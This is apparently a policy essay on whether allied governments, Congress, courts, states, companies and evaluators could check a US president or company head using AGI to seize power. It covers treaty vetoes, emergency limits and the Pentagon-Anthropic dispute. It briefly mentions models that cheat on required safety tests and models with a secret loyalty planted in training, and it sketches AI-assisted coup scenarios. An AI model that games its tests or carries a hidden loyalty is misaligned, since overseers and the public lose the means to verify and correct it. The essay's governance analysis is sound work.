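A veto could also block a measure that makes AI safer. MacAskill's draft treaty requires a supermajority to agree on the project's responsible scaling policy, which would set out the precautions it must take as its models become more capable. Suppose researchers discover that models can cheat on one of the required tests. If tightening the policy also needs a supermajority, governments impatient for the next model could block the change.

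The remedy is to make restrictions easier to add than to remove. For example, any three founders could pause a new use for two weeks, and a simple majority could add a safety test, but only a supermajority could remove one. Urgent repairs would need an exception, since halting the release of a security patch is unsafe.

Even this rule could help a would-be autocrat. A president could cite safety and use the American majority to cut journalists, companies and Congress off from the best models while his own staff kept access. The easy route should therefore be limited to restrictions that apply equally to the president's office.

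Frustrated governments also look for a route where nobody has a veto. Tsebelis gives an example from France, where President François Mitterrand refused to sign decrees proposed by a government of the opposing party. The government passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Similarly, an American president who lost a vote in the project might turn to a private company's model. To prevent this, the consent rule would have to cover certain uses of any sufficiently capable American model, whoever built it. Congress would find this broader rule much harder to accept, so the list of uses should be short.

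Deadlock can also shift power to people who were never meant to have it. Tsebelis argues that when politicians can't change the law, judges and bureaucrats become more active and independent. In an AGI project, the engineers and managers would have to make many of the decisions that a divided board could not. This might protect Americans from the president, but it could give a great deal of power to the head of the company building the AGI.

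Tsebelis's more serious warning is that a military regime may replace a presidential system that can't resolve its problems. A president who blamed foreign vetoes for a lost technological lead or an unanswered attack might win public support for abolishing those vetoes, and perhaps Congress's powers too.

### Would a veto survive an emergency?

For someone who fears a sudden seizure of power, the purpose of a veto is to cause delay. If one person could use AGI to take power overnight, a rule requiring him to wait three days and persuade five foreign governments would be worth some inefficiency.

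Whether a veto is worth the inefficiency it causes depends on how often claimed emergencies are pretexts. Suppose that letting a coup through would be 50 times as bad as delaying the response to a real emergency. A veto that always stopped coups would then be worth having if more than about 2% of claimed emergencies were pretexts. If it stopped only 40% of coups, the threshold would be about 5%. A veto on every emergency measure might not be worth having, since most emergencies are real. But a veto on using AGI to arrest politicians or take control of the armed forces easily would be, because real emergencies almost never require either.

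The treaty could let a president act at once in an emergency, but only for listed defensive purposes such as repairing computer networks, intercepting missiles or responding to an epidemic. The president would have to notify the allies and the leaders of both parties in Congress immediately. The permission would end after 72 hours unless Congress and five allies extended it, and the president could not declare a second emergency on the same grounds without their consent.

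In Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's executive coup scenario, the leader stages a cyberattack. Under the exception, he could use AGI to restore the power grid, just as an honest president could after a real attack. He could not lawfully use it to round up his opponents or guard a closed Congress, even for an hour. The short time limit would not be enough without the list of purposes, because 72 hours in command of a robot army might be enough for him to seize power.

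## Allied oversight compared with American domestic checks

Congress could put most of these emergency rules into American law without giving any foreign government a vote. Allied oversight is worth its drawbacks only if it adds something to the restraints Americans already have. A president can't dismiss an ally. But allies have no authority over American soldiers, police or companies, whereas a single federal judge can give orders to a whole government department.

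The best recent test of the domestic checks is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over how the armed forces may use AI. The dispute was partly about surveillance of Americans and weapons that need no soldiers, both of which would be very useful to a would-be autocrat.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

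Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also thought that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. If he is right about surveillance, a promise to use AI only lawfully would give Americans little protection from it.

Anthropic had no practical way to enforce either limit, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and could not alter or switch off a model the Pentagon was already running.

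Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

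Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and told every company that does business with the military to stop all business with Anthropic. Eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, issued orders to drop Claude, most of them within hours.

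The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company and temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the "supply chain risk" label under the second law. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with the Pentagon's AI supply during a war.

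In her full ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. But Lin also accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its own suppliers.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the label under the second law by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. The majority also held that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

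On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

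The label remains in force for now and bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. The Pentagon tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

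The courts have therefore limited the government's power to punish Anthropic, but neither court made the Pentagon accept the company's limits on surveillance and weapons. Protection from punishment still matters because it affects whether other companies will refuse Pentagon demands. Anthropic warns in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing them, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

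The Pentagon also has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that the armed forces can't plan properly if an important supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. A company head who could switch off the army's AI in a crisis would be dangerous too. Limits set by Congress would restrain a president without giving a company head that power.

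### How the checks compare

The table gives rough judgements about each check for the period when people still do most of the work of government. "Hinder" means to make a power grab harder or slower without being able to forbid it.

| Check | Would it learn early? | What could it do? | How fast? | Who could dismiss, buy or pressure it? | Would Americans accept its objection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
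| Congress | If insiders tell it | Stop a president or a company | Days to months | Party leaders, donors | Largely along party lines |
| Courts | Only when someone sues | Stop a president or a company, if officials obey | Days to months | Almost nobody | Mostly |
| States | Sometimes | Hinder both | Weeks to months | Washington, through money and federal law | Mostly in their own state |
| Armed forces and civil service | Yes | Stop a president or a company | Hours | The president | Mostly |
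| Company boards and staff | Yes, about their own models | Stop their company, hinder a president | Hours to days | The chief executive, investors | Some would |
| Outside evaluators | Yes, about models they test | Stop neither | Days to weeks | The company | Mainly experts |
| Rival companies | Sometimes | Hinder both | Days | The government, as a customer | Many would suspect their motives |
| Voters | Late | Stop a president, at an election | Up to four years | Anyone who controls what they hear | Yes |
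| Allies | If they have inspectors | Hinder both, or stop some uses if they hold a key | Hours to months | The president, with benefits and threats | Often not |

Congress has the most authority. It can ban a use of AI, refuse to fund it, or remove a president. It sometimes moves quickly, as when the House of Representatives impeached Trump a week after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. But only 57 senators voted to convict him, ten short of the required two-thirds, and the Senate has never removed a president.

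On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. About two and a half hours later, the lawmakers who had got inside voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. The United States, South Korea's most important ally, had no advance notice and played little part that night. Yoon's attempt might have ended differently if the troops had been more willing to use force.

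Courts were fairly quick in the Anthropic case, but the executive was much quicker. Agencies began dropping Claude within hours of the president's order, which Judge Lin blocked 27 days later. An attempt to seize power could be over by then. Judges also need someone with evidence to bring a case, and officials to carry out their rulings.

The agencies' speed is discouraging for anyone who relies on civil servants to resist. But switching software suppliers is a routine decision, and officials might be slower to obey an order to close Congress. The administration was also not entirely aligned on Anthropic, according to Curi (2026) in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, and news reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency was already using the company's new model, Mythos.

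A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, but staff and investors may not accept the decision. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave if he wasn't reinstated, and he was back within five days. Staff with enough power to overrule a board could also act against a chief executive who was plotting a coup, provided they found out and the company still needed them.

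Rival companies make it more likely that someone will expose a plot, but they are poorly suited to denying a president what he wants, because he needs only one of them to agree. If four companies could supply a suitable model and each independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse would be about 6%. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but the Pentagon could still turn to their employers for a replacement.

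Voters can remove a president without anyone's permission, but only at an election. They usually learn of an abuse after officials, journalists or courts have exposed it. Highly persuasive AI could weaken this check before polling day. If a president used AI to control the election, voters might have no lawful way to remove him.

### New oversight of the AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI and these groups jointly set the scope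 of the work. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The evaluators can't stop a company or a president. They might notice that a chief executive was getting special access to a model or had interfered with its training, and then tell the public. They are much less likely to notice a president's abuses. Anthropic itself can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, so an evaluator with an employee's access presumably can't either.

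The White House has also sought more information from companies. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In August a White House meeting between officials and the largest AI companies led to a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). The accord of 29 September continues this voluntary approach.

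The accord alone can't stop a company, because a company can decline to cooperate. But officials might respond to what they learn under it by using stronger powers, such as the export controls they imposed in June. The accord does nothing to stop a president, since the officials who carry it out answer to him. It could even help a dishonest president, who would learn what the newest models can do before Congress or his opponents did.

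State laws are harder for companies to escape. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

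These laws could expose a company's plot to take over the country, but a $1 million fine is too small to stop one. The Illinois audits and California's whistleblower protections seem more useful, because a chief executive can't lawfully cancel them as he might cancel an agreement with METR.

None of the three state laws could stop a president. States can't regulate federal agencies, and California's law excludes the federal government's lawful activities from the catastrophic risks it covers. States can resist a president in other ways, because they run elections and their governors command the National Guard until the president calls it into federal service.

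### What AI takes away and what an ally could replace

The strongest domestic checks depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. South Korea's lawmakers benefited from reluctant soldiers, and Lin's rulings mattered because officials complied with them. Forethought warns that if loyal AI systems replaced these people, strikes would lose their force too, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. A president could even replace the supporters who had helped him take power.

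An ally could make up for some of these losses. Officials who know about an abuse can leak it. If AI did their jobs, allied inspectors with access to records of how the government used its models could report the abuse instead. British testers could also do some of the work of the company engineers who now have a chance of spotting a secret loyalty in a model. And if an ally held part of an encryption key, some decisions, such as moving a new model to the armed forces, would again need human consent.

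Allies can't replace soldiers who refuse to fire. If a president had a loyal robot army in Washington, no foreign official would be in a position to disobey an order on the spot. Allies can't replace voters either, and they could exert only part of the pressure of a general strike, by withholding chips or closing their markets.

Americans can repair some of the damage themselves. Forethought wants the government to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends using the technology to enforce the terms of service. This would have changed the Anthropic dispute considerably, because the Pentagon could not have ignored limits on a model it was already running. It would also have made Hegseth's complaint about a private veto more accurate, so Congress or an independent agency should decide which terms to enforce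 this way.

Parts of a key could likewise go to Americans, such as the leaders of both parties in Congress and several state governors. Voters would probably accept these key-holders more readily than a Japanese prime minister. But the president commands federal police who could arrest them, and he could campaign to replace them with loyalists. Those police can't reach foreign key-holders, though the president could still use tariffs or threats against them. If the project locked each model with two keys, these Americans could hold the US key and the allies could hold the other. A president would then have to overcome two groups with different weaknesses, though this would add delay.

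### How foreign and domestic checks affect each other

Allies can strengthen domestic checks by giving courts and Congress evidence. Judges can't act on suspicions, and members of Congress may not know which documents to demand. An inspection report showing that the president's campaign staff had used an unreleased model would give both something specific to examine.

A president's opponents can also cite a treaty's commitments against him. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Accords, which included commitments on human rights. Soviet dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group the next year to publicise violations, and other groups soon copied it. The authorities imprisoned or exiled many of the Moscow group's members, and it disbanded in 1982. Its history suggests that a treaty can help people organise and attract attention, but can't protect them from a government that is willing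 to arrest them.

A treaty would be more useful to American dissidents while the courts were still independent, but only if Congress had written its terms into law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty can bind the United States internationally without being enforceable in American courts. A law banning AI loyal to one person would let an American company or official cite a statute when refusing to help build such AI, whereas Anthropic had only its own contract terms to rely on.

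Allies can also shelter dissenters. An engineer who discovered a secret loyalty might be more willing to reveal it if Canada had promised a visa, a job and protection from extradition. Someone trying to plant a secret loyalty would know this and might trust fewer colleagues. But a spy could use the same offer to take model weights abroad, so the promise should cover evidence of wrongdoing but not the weights.

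The main danger of allied oversight is a nationalist backlash, as in Guatemala. Hegseth accused Anthropic, an American company, of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. That accusation would be easier to make against a foreign government that really had a veto. Anthropic's supporters in court included former service secretaries, 149 former judges, civil-liberties groups and technology trade associations, but the docket lists no brief from a foreign government. The absence of one may have helped Anthropic, because it made the case harder to present as a foreign attack on the armed forces.

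Experiments suggest that Americans' reactions depend on what the foreigners do. In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested how Americans react to foreign interference in their elections. Even modest interference divided people by party. Americans were more likely to condemn it, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation if the foreign country had helped the other side. An allied inspection report published during a campaign could provoke the same reaction if it hurt one candidate, even if it was accurate.

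Foreign criticism was more effective in an experiment on Americans' views of the Paris climate agreement, reported in Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz's *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022). Criticism from other countries increased support for complying with the agreement, though the government could weaken this effect by defending its record. Democrats were more receptive than Republicans, and criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from non-allies.

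Neither experiment involved a foreign veto over AI or a president seizing power. But they suggest that allies should point to a specific promise the United States has made and avoid appearing to support a party. They also suggest that critics gain less trust from being allies than supporters of allied oversight might hope. Criticism might work best if Americans from both parties made it first and allies supplied the evidence.

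### Whether effort is better spent at home

The case for concentrating on domestic reforms is that American institutions have more authority than allies, can act faster and face less suspicion. Congress can forbid an abuse that allies could only condemn. Domestic reforms also don't require eight foreign governments to agree. Allies didn't help in the Anthropic dispute, and they probably could have done little beyond buying more of the company's services.

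The case for adding allies is that they could succeed when domestic checks have failed. A president's party might control Congress, and judges might defer to him because the country was at war, as the appeals court partly did in April. Neither would directly affect whether Britain withheld its part of a key.

How much allied oversight adds to domestic checks depends on whether the two tend to fail together. Suppose domestic checks would fail to stop 20% of attempts to seize power, and allies on their own would fail to stop 60%. If the failures are independent, both would fail in 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, of attempts. Adding allied oversight would then reduce the share of attempts that succeed by two-fifths, even though allies alone would fail to stop most of them.

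Failures that share a cause reduce this benefit. A correlation of zero means that a domestic failure doesn't change the chance of an allied one, while a higher correlation means they happen together more often. With correlation r, the chance that both fail is:

0.2 × 0.6 + r × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.12 + 0.196r

| Correlation between failures | Chance that allies succeed when domestic checks fail | Chance that both fail |
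|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 40% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 18% |
| 0.41 | 0% | 20% |

A correlation of 0.2 halves the benefit, and one of about 0.41 removes it. At that point, allies acting alone would still stop 40% of all attempts, but Americans would have stopped all of those attempts anyway.

Suppose a domestic reform could cut the domestic failure rate from 20% to 15%. Without allies, this would reduce the risk by a quarter. Adding allies instead would reduce it by more if the correlation between domestic and allied failures were below about 0.15, and by less if it were higher. Doing both would bring the risk down to 9% if the failures were independent.

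A backlash against allied involvement could cancel its benefit. If allies corrected a fifth of domestic failures, but accusations of foreign meddling raised the domestic failure rate from 20% to 25%, the overall risk would be 25% × 80%, or 20%, the same as without allies.

The correlation between failures of American checks and failures of allied oversight probably differs a lot between threats. It should be fairly low for a president who works by dismissing officials, intimidating companies and relying on his party, since these methods have less effect abroad. It should be high for a well-hidden secret loyalty in an AI model, because American and British testers use similar methods and depend on the same companies for access. A real war would also raise it, since Congress, judges and allied governments would all be reluctant to obstruct the president.

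This is a reason to use allies mainly against presidential abuses and to spend more at home on detecting secret loyalties, since an allied team with the same tools would add less to that detection work. Allied testers could reduce the chance of missing the same things as American testers by developing their own methods and keeping older models that they had examined themselves.

Some reforms would strengthen both allied oversight and American domestic checks. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes that Congress create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture. The proposal also includes a path towards mutual recognition, under which the United States and its allies would accept each other's reviews. It addresses the security risks of models, not coups, but Congress could also require the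 agency to look for secret loyalties in models and report to both parties. Allied testers could then check its findings. If a president shut the agency down, the allies would still have the results it had shared.
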